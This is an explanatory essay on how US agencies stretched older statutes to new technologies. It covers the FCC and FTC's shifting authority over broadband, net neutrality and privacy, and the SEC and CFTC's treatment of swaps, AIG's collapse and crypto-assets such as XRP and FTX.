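In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable broadband was purely an information service. Brand X, a small California internet provider that wanted to use the cable companies' lines, was among those who challenged the ruling. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already held that cable broadband was partly a telecommunications service. LexPlug's *National Cable & Telecomms. Ass'n v. Brand X Internet Servs* explains that the court considered itself bound by that decision and set the FCC's ruling aside.

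The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). The dispute was about what a cable company "offers". Justice Thomas, for the majority, reasoned that customers see a single finished product, internet access, so the FCC could reasonably conclude that the company was not also offering transmission. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that nobody would say a pizzeria that delivers doesn't offer delivery. Under the deference courts then gave to agencies, the FCC's reading only had to be reasonable. The majority added that an agency could adopt a new reading of a statute even after a court had interpreted it, unless the court had found the statute clear.

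Over the next two years the FCC gave the same classification to broadband over telephone wires, power lines and mobile networks. This left it little power to impose *net neutrality*, the principle that a broadband provider should not block or slow lawful content or favour companies that pay it. In 2008 the FCC reprimanded Comcast, a cable company, for slowing file-sharing traffic, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down that order in 2010. The FCC issued general rules the same year. The court struck down most of them in 2014 because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies that the FCC itself had declared not to be common carriers.

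The FCC removed that obstacle in 2015 by reclassifying broadband as a telecommunications service. It could then ban blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes outright, and apply the Act's privacy duty for telephone companies to broadband providers. It used a separate power to waive most other Title II requirements, including price regulation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016.

After the presidency changed hands, the FCC voted in December 2017 to make broadband an information service again, effective June 2018. Providers still had to disclose how they managed their networks, but the FCC left it to the FTC to act if their practices did not match their disclosures. The D.C. Circuit also upheld this classification in 2019 but refused to let the FCC forbid all state net neutrality laws. In April 2024, under President Biden, the FCC restored the 2015 classification and most of the accompanying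 rules. It argued that Title II would also help it keep companies controlled by hostile governments out of American broadband networks. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order before it took effect.

The votes in 2015, 2017 and 2024 were all 3–2 along party lines. Congress did not change the wording of the two definitions during those nine years.

### The 2025 ruling

On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 order. The previous June, the Supreme Court had ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so the judges had to find the best reading of the Act themselves.

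The judges based their reasoning on the word "capability". The FCC had argued that Netflix or Google provides the information service and the broadband company only carries the data. The judges replied that a provider need not handle the information itself, as long as customers who pay for broadband gain the ability to retrieve a film from Netflix's computers. They found support elsewhere in the 1996 Act, which refers to an information service "that provides access to the Internet", and in the FCC's own view of the law in the years after Congress passed it.

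The FCC's best objection was that this reasoning would also make telephone service an information service. A telephone customer can retrieve information by calling a friend or listening to voicemail, yet everyone agrees that telephone service is a telecommunications service. The judges answered that a caller's speech is not stored data, and that voicemail is a side feature of a service that mainly transmits. That is a fair description of the telephone, but the FCC thought it described broadband equally well. Most broadband customers today get their email, storage and entertainment from other companies, and want their provider to move the data quickly. On the other hand, all nine justices in *Brand X* had accepted that internet access, considered apart from the line, was an information service. The 1996 wording can be read either way, which is why the same appeals court could uphold both readings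 when it deferred to the FCC.

Mobile broadband came under a separate provision, and the FCC lost there too. A mobile service is a common carrier if it connects with "the public switched network". The FCC read this phrase to include internet addresses, but the judges held that it meant the ten-digit telephone system when Congress wrote it in 1993. Because they decided both points on the text, they did not consider whether the major questions doctrine also barred the order.

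Unless Congress acts, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). In the summer of 2025, the advocacy groups that had defended the rules decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

### How the FTC came to police privacy

The FTC had no internet statute. Its founding law of 1914 prohibited "unfair methods of competition", a phrase Congress left vague because businesses could have evaded a fixed list of offences. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which let the FTC act on harm to consumers even if no competitor had suffered.

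A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Unfairness is a broader idea, and in the 1970s the FTC used it boldly, most famously in a proposal to restrict television advertising to children. Congress reacted angrily and curbed the agency. In 1980 the FTC set out a narrower test, and in 1994 Congress wrote a version of it into the statute. A practice is unfair only if it meets all three conditions:

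1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for finding it unfair. Congress has made it hard for the FTC to issue general rules under its power over unfair practices by requiring extra hearings and findings at each stage. The agency has therefore developed its privacy law mostly through cases against individual companies.

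The FTC brought the first internet privacy case in 1998 against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages built by about two million members. It alleged that GeoCities had misled members, including children, about how it would use the details they gave when they joined, and had shared some of those details with outside marketers. GeoCities settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to post a clear privacy notice and to get parents' consent before collecting information from young children. The FTC's legal theory was that a privacy policy is a promise and breaking it is deception. But most companies had no federal duty to publish a policy, so a company could avoid liability under this theory by making no promises about privacy.

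The FTC could close part of that gap with its authority over unfair practices, which it used against companies with poor data security. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment details for more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC said that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham argued that unfairness did not cover cybersecurity, and that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected both arguments. It held that the three-part test gave Wyndham fair notice, particularly after the second break-in. The ruling confirmed that a law written before electronic computers could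 require a company to protect its customers' data.

LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, was more successful. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security firm found the file, offered LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, gave the evidence to the FTC. LabMD stopped testing in 2014 and blamed the cost of the FTC's investigation. Although nobody showed that a patient had suffered identity theft, the FTC ordered LabMD to create a "reasonable" security programme. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta cancelled the order as too vague to enforce, because it did not specify anything that LabMD had to do or stop doing. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the laboratory's carelessness had been unfair. The FTC could therefore continue to treat careless security as unfair,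 but it wrote more detailed orders afterwards.

The FTC's biggest loss of power came in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday lending rather than privacy. A lower court had ordered the owner of a payday lender that deceived its borrowers to pay about $1.3 billion. The FTC had sought the money under a provision that lets it ask a court for a "permanent injunction". Lower courts had accepted this use of the provision for some forty years, and by the FTC's count it had returned about $11 billion to consumers in the five years before the ruling. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an injunction is an order to stop and does not include repayment. The FTC can still seek money by slower routes, mainly where a company has broken a specific rule or order.

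### Who could stop a provider from selling browsing histories?

Suppose a telephone company that also sells broadband wants to sell advertisers a record of every website its customers visit. The agency responsible for regulating that sale has changed twice since 2015, and the legal requirements have changed more often.

| After | Responsible agency | What the law required of the company |
|---|---|---|
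| The 2015 reclassification | FCC | A general duty to keep customer information confidential, with no detailed broadband rules |
| The 2016 privacy rules | FCC | The customer's prior consent, once the rule took effect |
| Their repeal in April 2017 | FCC | The general duty only |
| The 2018 *AT&T Mobility* ruling and, that June, the return to "information service" | FTC | No deception and no unfair injury |
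| The 2025 Sixth Circuit ruling | FTC | The same |

Before 2015, the FTC oversaw broadband privacy, a field in which it had nearly two decades of experience. In 2015 the FCC declared broadband a common-carrier service and took over, but it had no suitable rules ready. It had found its telephone privacy rules a poor fit and suspended them for broadband. The FCC's *Fact Sheet* of October 2016 acknowledged that no rules then specified how providers could use and share customers' data.

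The FCC issued the replacement that autumn in *Protecting the Privacy of Customers of Broadband and Other Telecommunications Services* (2016). A provider would need a customer's opt-in consent, meaning express permission given in advance, before using or sharing sensitive information for purposes such as advertising. The FCC counted browsing history as sensitive. The law firm ZwillGen noted that this went beyond the FTC's privacy framework, which did not list browsing history or app use as sensitive.

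The FCC justified the stricter standard by pointing to an internet provider's position in the network, which let it see all of a customer's unencrypted traffic. By comparison, only Google, Facebook and Twitter could track visitors across more than a tenth of the million most popular websites, and none of the three reached more than about a quarter of web pages. Critics thought this was a poor reason to treat the two kinds of company differently. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Hotly Anticipated Broadband Privacy Order Released* (2016), called the FCC's claim that providers see more than other online companies "erroneous". The critics' case is stronger now that nearly all major websites encrypt their pages, but the FCC's argument still has some force because providers can usually still see which sites a customer visits.

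The consent rule never took effect because Congress cancelled the privacy rules in spring 2017. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn a recent regulation by simple majority votes that cannot be filibustered. The same law forbids an agency to reissue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law authorizing it. The FCC was still responsible for enforcing a confidentiality duty, but it could no longer bring back the consent rule on its own.

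The FCC's new leaders planned to return broadband to the FTC, but an unrelated lawsuit had put that plan in doubt. Starting in 2011, AT&T sharply slowed the connections of customers on "unlimited" data plans after they used a set amount of data, whether or not the network was busy. The FTC sued in 2014, and AT&T replied that as a telephone company it was a common carrier, so everything it did was exempt from FTC authority. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 2016. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC in Its Authority* describes the gap in oversight that both agencies saw in that decision. If broadband became an information service again, the FCC would lose most of its authority over it, and the FTC would still be unable to act against any broadband provider that also ran a telephone network.

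A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision in February 2018. Judge McKeown (2018), in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, traced the exemption to 1914, when Congress wanted to keep the FTC from conflicting with the agency that already regulated railways. Transport companies of that era also ran amusement parks, which courts did not treat as common carriage. The exemption therefore covers only a company's common-carriage activities. AT&T was exempt when it carried telephone calls, but answerable to the FTC for any service that was not common carriage. Kelley Drye's *Support for FTC Jurisdiction Over Broadband* noted that this fit well with the FCC's plan to stop regulating how broadband providers treat consumers.

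An exemption that Congress wrote to keep the agencies' authority from overlapping nearly left a gap in oversight. The agencies avoided this gap because eleven judges reheard a case about slow downloads shortly before the FCC gave up its authority.

The FTC now has jurisdiction over the sale, but it can't require consent in advance as the FCC's rule would have. If the company promised not to sell the records, selling them is deceptive. If its privacy policy clearly discloses the sale, the FTC must usually prove unfairness. It would have to show that the sale causes substantial injury, which is difficult when the immediate result is more targeted advertising. It has a stronger argument that customers can't reasonably avoid the injury, because many can't switch providers. According to the FCC, about half of Americans had only one provider of fast home broadband in 2016. The FTC would also have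 to show that the injury outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition, and the company would respond that advertising revenue keeps prices down.

The FTC has also made the unfairness argument against Avast, which sells antivirus software. In 2024 Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million after the FTC accused it of collecting and selling users' browsing records without adequate notice or consent. Avast had advertised its software as protection against online tracking, so the case included deception as well. Because Avast settled, no judge ruled on whether the sale alone was unfair. The FTC would have a harder case against a broadband provider with a franker privacy policy.

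Mobile companies are common carriers when they provide telephone service, so the FCC still enforces their duty to protect information about those customers, including their location. It does not protect records of what customers read online on the same phones. In 2024 the FCC fined the largest carriers almost $200 million for letting outsiders obtain location data (Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions*, 2026). AT&T and Verizon argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial, but on 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies*, 2026). The Court reasoned that the FCC's order does not by itself oblige a company to pay, so a company can refuse and contest the penalty in court first.

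### The case for acting afterwards

Supporters of the FTC's approach argue that it suited a medium nobody could predict. No legislator in 1998 could have written sensible rules for smartphones or social networks, but a ban on deception and unfair injury applied to both as soon as they appeared, and companies did not need permission to try new ideas. Congress observed in the 1996 Act that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". After the 2025 ruling, the broadband companies that had brought the case praised this "light-touch approach" in a statement quoted in NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC's Title II Order*, and predicted more investment and competition.

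The approach also lets an agency judge conduct by its facts. A network operator may have good reason to slow some traffic during congestion, and a general ban on slowing traffic has to anticipate every such reason. In its much narrower complaint against AT&T, the FTC alleged that the company had sold an "unlimited" plan and then limited it without properly telling its customers. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the FTC's settlements had become a kind of common law of privacy, which company lawyers studied much as they would court decisions. The FTC later applied the same statutory language in cases about AI products.

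Events after 2018 give this view some support. Advocates of net neutrality had warned that providers would soon block websites or sell fast lanes, but no widespread blocking followed. It's hard to know how much federal restraint contributed to this outcome, because California and several other states passed their own net neutrality laws, and providers knew that another election could bring the federal rules back. Studies also disagree about whether the 2015 rules reduced investment, partly because companies plan their networks years ahead and each classification lasted only briefly.

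The same cases also show the weaknesses of FTC enforcement. AT&T began slowing its customers' data in 2011 and settled for $60 million in 2019, after more than three years of argument over jurisdiction alone. The sum was small relative to AT&T's revenue, and since *AMG Capital* the FTC would find even that harder to obtain. Under its general power, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, only for violating an existing order. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 under an order that required no payment. While the order was in force, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million users, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order. The penalty was the largest the FTC had collected for a privacy violation, but it did not recover the data.

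After-the-fact enforcement works well for harms that are visible and repairable, such as a misleading data plan. It does not work well for a leaked medical record, because the patient may never learn of the leak and no court can make the record secret again. The FTC's power also covers injury that is "likely", but the LabMD case showed how much a company can contest when the injury has not yet happened.

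### How long a reinterpretation lasts

The FCC's 2002 classification lasted thirteen years because successive commissions agreed with it. The 2015 classification was in force for three years, and the 2024 classification never took effect. Freeman and Spence expected adaptations to last if they survived in court, but the 2015 order was no longer in force two years after the court upheld it. The judges found only that the FCC's reading was permissible, and under *Brand X* the opposite reading could be permissible too. The main broadband companies also had little reason to adjust to a rule they expected the next president's appointees to repeal.

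The FTC's reinterpretation has been far more stable, although the words it relies on are vaguer. Commissioners of both parties supported the privacy cases, and most companies settled instead of fighting. Congress also wrote parts of the FTC's approach into statute. It added the unfairness test four years before the GeoCities settlement. In October 1998, two months after the FTC announced that settlement, Congress passed a children's online privacy law that made parental consent a general requirement for sites that collect young children's data. That requirement is still in force. The FTC has not established a general privacy requirement for adults on its own. In 2022 it asked for comments on a general rule about commercial surveillance, but it had not proposed one when its leadership changed in January 2025.

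The Sixth Circuit wrote that it could now "end the FCC's vacillations", and a court's best reading of a statute is harder for a new administration to reverse than an agency's reasonable one. But judges can only interpret the two categories that Congress set out in 1996. The ruling settled which category broadband belongs to, and left customers without the protections that Congress attached to the other. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had expected those protections to stop the sale of location data without consent. In *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), it called the decision a significant blow to privacy.

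States have taken on some of the regulation of broadband providers. Their net neutrality laws stayed in effect after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. Maine has required broadband providers to get consent before selling browsing histories since 2020. In November 2026, California told the federal government that it would accept $1.8 billion in broadband funds but did not believe it had to stop enforcing its net neutrality law, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*.

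The ruling has also made it harder for the FCC to override state regulation. In August, Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says* reported that a Minneapolis suburb had asked the FCC to stay out of a dispute with a broadband provider, arguing that broadband is not a telecommunications service. The industry escaped federal regulation by showing that the FCC lacked authority, but it now wants the FCC to overrule the states. In September, Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reported that a cable industry group had argued that the FCC can still stop states from regulating broadband prices.

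Congress could settle both questions with a statute. In June 2026 a House panel held a hearing on a Republican draft of a national privacy law. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) described the draft as its supporters' alternative to European regulation. Nearly two dozen states already had their own privacy laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*, and opponents objected that the draft favoured companies over consumers.

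## Swaps and crypto-assets under older financial laws, 1998 to today

Whether broadband came under the FCC or the FTC depended on which of two legal categories it belonged to. American financial law similarly divides products between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Two products have caused much of the trouble with this division: swaps, which banks began trading in the early 1980s, and crypto-assets, digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a shared electronic ledger.

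### The border between securities and futures

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash, to oversee stocks, bonds and other securities. A company that sells securities to the public normally has to register them and publish details of its finances, and the exchanges and brokers that handle them must register too. Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to oversee futures, which are contracts that set a price now for something the parties will trade later. Farmers and grain merchants were early users, but the 1974 law defined "commodity" to include nearly anything a futures contract might cover, including interest rates. With few exceptions, a futures contract was illegal unless it was traded on an exchange that the CFTC supervised.

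Some products are both securities and futures. In 1989 the SEC allowed stock exchanges to trade "index participations", contracts that followed the value of a basket of shares. Chicago's futures exchanges sued, and the federal appeals court there found that the contracts had features of each. Because the CFTC had exclusive authority over futures, the stock exchanges had to stop trading the product, although nobody had shown that it harmed investors. A product that is neither a security nor a future escapes both agencies' rules on registration, disclosure and the handling of customers' money.

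Swaps were hard to classify. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange payments calculated on a sum, the notional amount, that never changes hands. Suppose the notional amount is $100 million, and a company agrees to pay a bank 6 percent a year in return for the current market rate. If the market rate is 5 percent, the company owes the bank the difference, $1 million. A business with a variable-rate loan can use a swap to fix its interest costs. A swap resembles a futures contract because its value depends on later prices, but the parties negotiate it privately.

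That resemblance worried dealers. If a court decided that a swap was a future, the party losing money on it could refuse to pay on the ground that the contract was illegal. The CFTC promised in 1989 to leave most swaps alone, and in January 1993, using a new power from Congress, it formally exempted swaps between large or sophisticated parties if the contracts were not standardized or traded on a common platform. The bans on fraud and manipulation still applied. The CFTC did not decide whether swaps were futures.

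### Brooksley Born's questions

Brooksley Born, a lawyer who had chaired the CFTC since 1996, thought the exemption needed another look. On 7 May 1998 the agency published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release", which is a set of questions issued before any decision to propose a rule. It covered swaps and similar private derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else. It cited an industry survey that put the notional value of the main interest-rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Their market value was only about 3 percent of that, some $860 billion, but congressional auditors had identified 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives.

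The CFTC asked whether dealers should register, hold minimum capital, keep records and report their trades. It also asked how it should treat new systems for trading and settling swaps centrally. It wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was as open to easing its restrictions as to adding more. Any new restriction would apply only to contracts made afterward.

Other financial regulators had already argued with Born about derivatives at a meeting in April, according to *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an account by the watchdog group POGO based on government documents later made public. On the day the release came out, the Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the SEC responded with a *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998). They expressed "grave concerns", questioned how far the CFTC's jurisdiction extended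 and offered to seek legislation.

Critics of the CFTC's release had a serious legal argument. The SEC told Congress that the CFTC could attach conditions to its exemption only if swaps were futures or commodity options, so even considering new conditions implied that they were. Existing swaps on a single company's shares might therefore be void, because Congress had banned futures on single stocks and the CFTC had no power to grant exemptions from the ban. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony*, Summers told senators that the release worried everyone with an interest in the market. Like many economists at the time, he also believed that the institutions trading swaps could protect themselves.

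Born pointed out that the release left every existing exemption in place. The Treasury had drafted a bill to restrain the CFTC, and testified that it had negotiated compromise wording with industry participants who wanted a broader bill. *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998) records her warning to a House committee that the bill would prevent the CFTC from acting in a swaps market emergency. She repeated the warning in the Senate six days later. Her critics were right that the legal doubt could do damage, but Congress could have removed it by declaring existing swaps enforceable, without stopping the CFTC from asking whether dealers held enough capital.

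In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with more than $1 trillion in notional derivatives, nearly collapsed. Regulators had known little about its positions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden failure could hurt those who had traded with the fund, so it persuaded a group of large financial firms to put in $3.6 billion. The next month, Congress barred the CFTC from issuing new swap rules for about six months.

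### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000

The agriculture committees of Congress, which oversee the CFTC, asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets to study swaps. The group consisted of the four officials who had quarrelled in 1998, or their successors. At a later Senate hearing, the committee's chairman said the request followed the hedge fund's near collapse and signs that the CFTC might regulate swaps on its own. The group reported in November 1999, after Born had left office, and unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's statute. It reasoned that these parties didn't need the protection the law gave small investors, that interest rates and currencies were hard to manipulate, and that legal uncertainty would drive business abroad.

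The CFTC had begun moving the same way under its new chairman. In June 2000 it proposed a broad exemption in *Exemption for Bilateral Transactions* (2000). Congress went further than an exemption, which a later commission could withdraw. In December 2000 it attached the Commodity Futures Modernization Act to a large spending bill, removing most swaps between large parties from the CFTC's authority. The act let the SEC pursue fraud in swaps on securities but barred it from requiring their registration or writing preventive rules for them. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made swaps unenforceable and exempted much electronic energy trading, an exemption the Working Group had not recommended.

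Bank regulators could still examine a bank that dealt in swaps, but nobody was responsible for the market as a whole. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from the world's central banks, put the notional value of privately traded derivatives at $95 trillion at the end of 2000 and $673 trillion in June 2008. Their gross market value, a better measure of what the parties had at stake, rose from about $3 trillion to $20 trillion. Credit default swaps grew faster, from $6 trillion in notional value at the end of 2004 to $58 trillion at the end of 2007.

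### A savings-bank regulator for AIG

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. Insurance law requires an insurer to keep reserves against such losses, but New York's insurance department advised in 2000 that a credit default swap was not insurance if the buyer could collect without suffering a loss. The CFTC and the SEC also had little role in overseeing these swaps, so a seller that was not a bank could sell as many as its customers would allow.

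American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, sold credit default swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. The notional value of these swaps rose from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007. Nearly $80 billion of that covered securities built largely from American mortgages, many of them made to borrowers with poor credit. AIG's managers thought they would almost certainly never have to pay. But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the securities lost market value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. By September 2008 both had happened, and AIG could not raise the money. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion on 16 September, and the government's commitments eventually exceeded $180 billion.

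AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), because it owned a small savings bank. The OTS ordinarily oversaw savings banks and their home loans, but it also had authority over AIG's parent company and could examine the whole group. It had told European regulators that it was AIG's consolidated supervisor. John Reich, a former OTS director, later admitted to investigators that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how large AIG's liability on credit default swaps was. The rule that based OTS jurisdiction on owning a savings bank had placed a very large and unusual firm under an agency without the staff or experience to understand it.

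Some of AIG's losses came from businesses that state regulators supervised. Its life insurance companies lost about $21 billion in 2008 after lending out securities and investing much of the collateral in mortgage bonds.

### How much of the crisis was due to swaps

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009. In the commission's January 2011 report, the six members appointed by Democrats concluded that privately traded derivatives had "contributed significantly" to the crisis, and called the 2000 Act a key turning point. They gave three reasons. Credit default swaps reassured investors in mortgage securities, which helped keep money flowing into poor loans. The swaps also made it possible to create "synthetic" securities, which held no mortgages and multiplied the bets on existing ones. And when house prices fell, nobody could tell which firms would fail if AIG or another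 large dealer did, so lenders lent less to all of them.

The four Republican appointees dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas listed ten essential causes, which included a worldwide credit bubble and too much borrowing by financial firms, but not swaps. They noted that Britain, Spain and Ireland had also had housing bubbles, under different laws. Peter Wallison blamed government policies that encouraged risky mortgages. He wrote that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps, and called it an outlier. His argument has some support from what happened after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when traders settled about $72 billion of credit default swaps on its debt with net payments of only $5 billion.

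The dissenters make a good case that there would have been a housing crash without swaps. They are less convincing about the panic that followed. A single outlier, AIG, needed a $180 billion rescue, and the Lehman figure became known only after the contracts had settled. With a reporting requirement like the one Born had asked about, regulators could have learned much earlier how concentrated AIG's positions were. But it's uncertain whether her agency would have imposed one in time. In 1998 the market for credit default swaps was tiny, and the CFTC had only about 600 staff and had not yet proposed anything.

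### What Dodd-Frank repaired

The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, explicitly divided swaps between the two agencies. The CFTC oversees those on interest rates, currencies, commodities and broad stock indexes, while the SEC oversees those on a single security or loan, or on a narrow group of securities. Most standardized swaps must now pass through a clearing house, a company that stands between the two parties, collects collateral from both and pays if one of them fails. AIG's mortgage swaps were too customized to be cleared this way. For such contracts, the Act provides for capital requirements and for dealers to collect collateral from the start, so that a seller cannot promise billions without setting money aside. Dealers must also register and report their trades. Born's release had raised nearly all of these subjects twelve years earlier. The requirements took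 effect slowly, and the SEC did not start registering dealers in its share of the market until 2021.

The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has since applied older lending laws to lenders' use of AI. It also set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the Treasury secretary and the heads of the financial agencies meet. The council must by law look for gaps in regulation that could threaten financial stability. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, it can place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision, whatever legal form the company's products take.

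The Financial Stability Oversight Council's power to designate individual firms for stricter oversight is among the legal tools best suited to catching the next AIG, but the council has hardly used it. It designated four firms between 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a federal judge to cancel its designation in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had rescinded the other three.

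### Orange groves and XRP

Crypto-assets brought back the older question of what counts as a security. The statutory definition lists familiar instruments such as stocks and bonds, and adds the vague term "investment contract". The Supreme Court explained that term in 1946, in a case about the W. J. Howey Company, which sold strips of Florida orange grove to people who mostly lived far away and had no intention of farming. Howey's service company tended the trees, sold the fruit and shared out the profits. Under what lawyers now call the *Howey* test, an investment contract exists when

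1. a person invests money,
2. in a common enterprise,
3. with a reasonable expectation of profit from the efforts of others.

The Supreme Court held that the way Howey sold orange groves made the sales securities offerings, even though a grove itself is not a security. The Court wanted its test to be flexible so that promoters could not avoid the law by inventing new schemes.

In 2017 the SEC applied the test to tokens sold by an online investment fund called The DAO. Over the next seven years it developed its position mostly by suing companies. Its best-known case was against Ripple, which promotes a token called XRP for cross-border payments. Ripple had sold about $728 million of XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions, and in July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres found that these sales met every part of the test. The buyers had paid money. Ripple had pooled it and used it to develop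 the market for XRP, so the buyers would gain or lose together. Ripple's marketing had led them to expect that its work would raise the token's price.

Ripple had also sold about $757 million of XRP on exchanges, where software matches buyers and sellers anonymously. Torres held that these sales were not investment contracts. She reasoned that buyers could not tell whether their money was going to Ripple or to a stranger, so they had no grounds to expect Ripple to use it to make the token more valuable. Securities law therefore covered Ripple's direct sales of XRP to hedge funds but not its sales to ordinary investors through an app.

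This is an odd result for a law meant largely to protect ordinary investors. Within weeks, another judge in the same courthouse, Jed Rakoff, rejected the distinction between buyers on an exchange and other buyers in a case against the crypto company Terraform, because a company's public promises can reach both groups just as easily. Ripple paid a $125 million penalty, and both sides dropped their appeals in 2025, so no higher court chose between the two views.

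### Spot trading and the collapse of FTX

A token that isn't a security is usually a commodity in the broad legal sense, but that gives the CFTC only part of the authority it would need to supervise trading. The agency fully regulates futures on the token. In a *spot* sale, where the buyer pays and receives the token at once, it can act only against fraud and manipulation. It generally can't require a spot exchange to register, submit to inspections or keep customers' assets separate from its own. Congress had seen little need for such powers when spot trading meant merchants buying wheat or copper. But a crypto exchange often acts as marketplace, broker and custodian for millions of individuals, roles that securities law normally keeps apart or regulates closely. State licences and federal money-laundering rules covered parts of this business. In October 2022, the Financial Stability Oversight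 Council pointed out the remaining gap in oversight and asked Congress to give federal regulators authority over spot trading in tokens that are not securities.

FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt a month later. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. But LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, stayed solvent, and its customers' property was still there. LedgerX was registered with the CFTC and had to keep that property separate.

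The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that an American spot-market law would have prevented the fraud. FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and officially closed it to Americans, who used a smaller affiliate. Taking customers' money was already a crime, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in 2024. But the spot market had no inspector who could have checked the accounts while the money was still there.

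### The SEC changes course

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, tried to close the gap by arguing that the vast majority of tokens were securities. This position would have made most crypto exchanges illegal unless they registered with the SEC. In March 2024 a federal judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, go forward. Critics, including some of the SEC's own commissioners, called the agency's approach "regulation by enforcement" because it was suing companies without having written rules suited to tokens.

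After President Trump took office, the SEC created a Crypto Task Force and dropped the Coinbase case. In March 2026 it published its own classification, with the CFTC's agreement, in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). The document describes three kinds of token that are not in themselves securities: digital commodities, collectibles and tools. "Digital securities", such as shares in token form, are still securities. A digital commodity gets its value from a working computer network and from supply and demand, not from the efforts of a company's managers. The agencies named 16 examples, including bitcoin and XRP. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026) reported that the SEC's fact sheet also listed stablecoins as "not securities", although under the full text that depends on the coin.

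The *Howey* test still applies to the way someone sells a token. The law firm Davis Polk points out that a token can remain tied to its issuer's promises when investors resell it on an exchange, which makes the resale a securities transaction. An exchange therefore has to know what work the issuer promised and whether that work is finished.

In August 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would let an issuer certify that its investment contract had "ceased to exist" once the issuer had completed or permanently abandoned the essential work it promised, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026). The SEC could challenge the certificate. The arrangement resembles the USDA's cancelled plant rule, which let developers decide whether their own products were exempt. The value of the SEC's version will depend on how often the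 agency checks. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes two further exemptions from registration, one for start-ups raising up to $5 million over four years and one for offerings of up to $75 million. Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading* reports that in September the SEC also allowed some crypto projects to support trading in tokenized stocks for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers.

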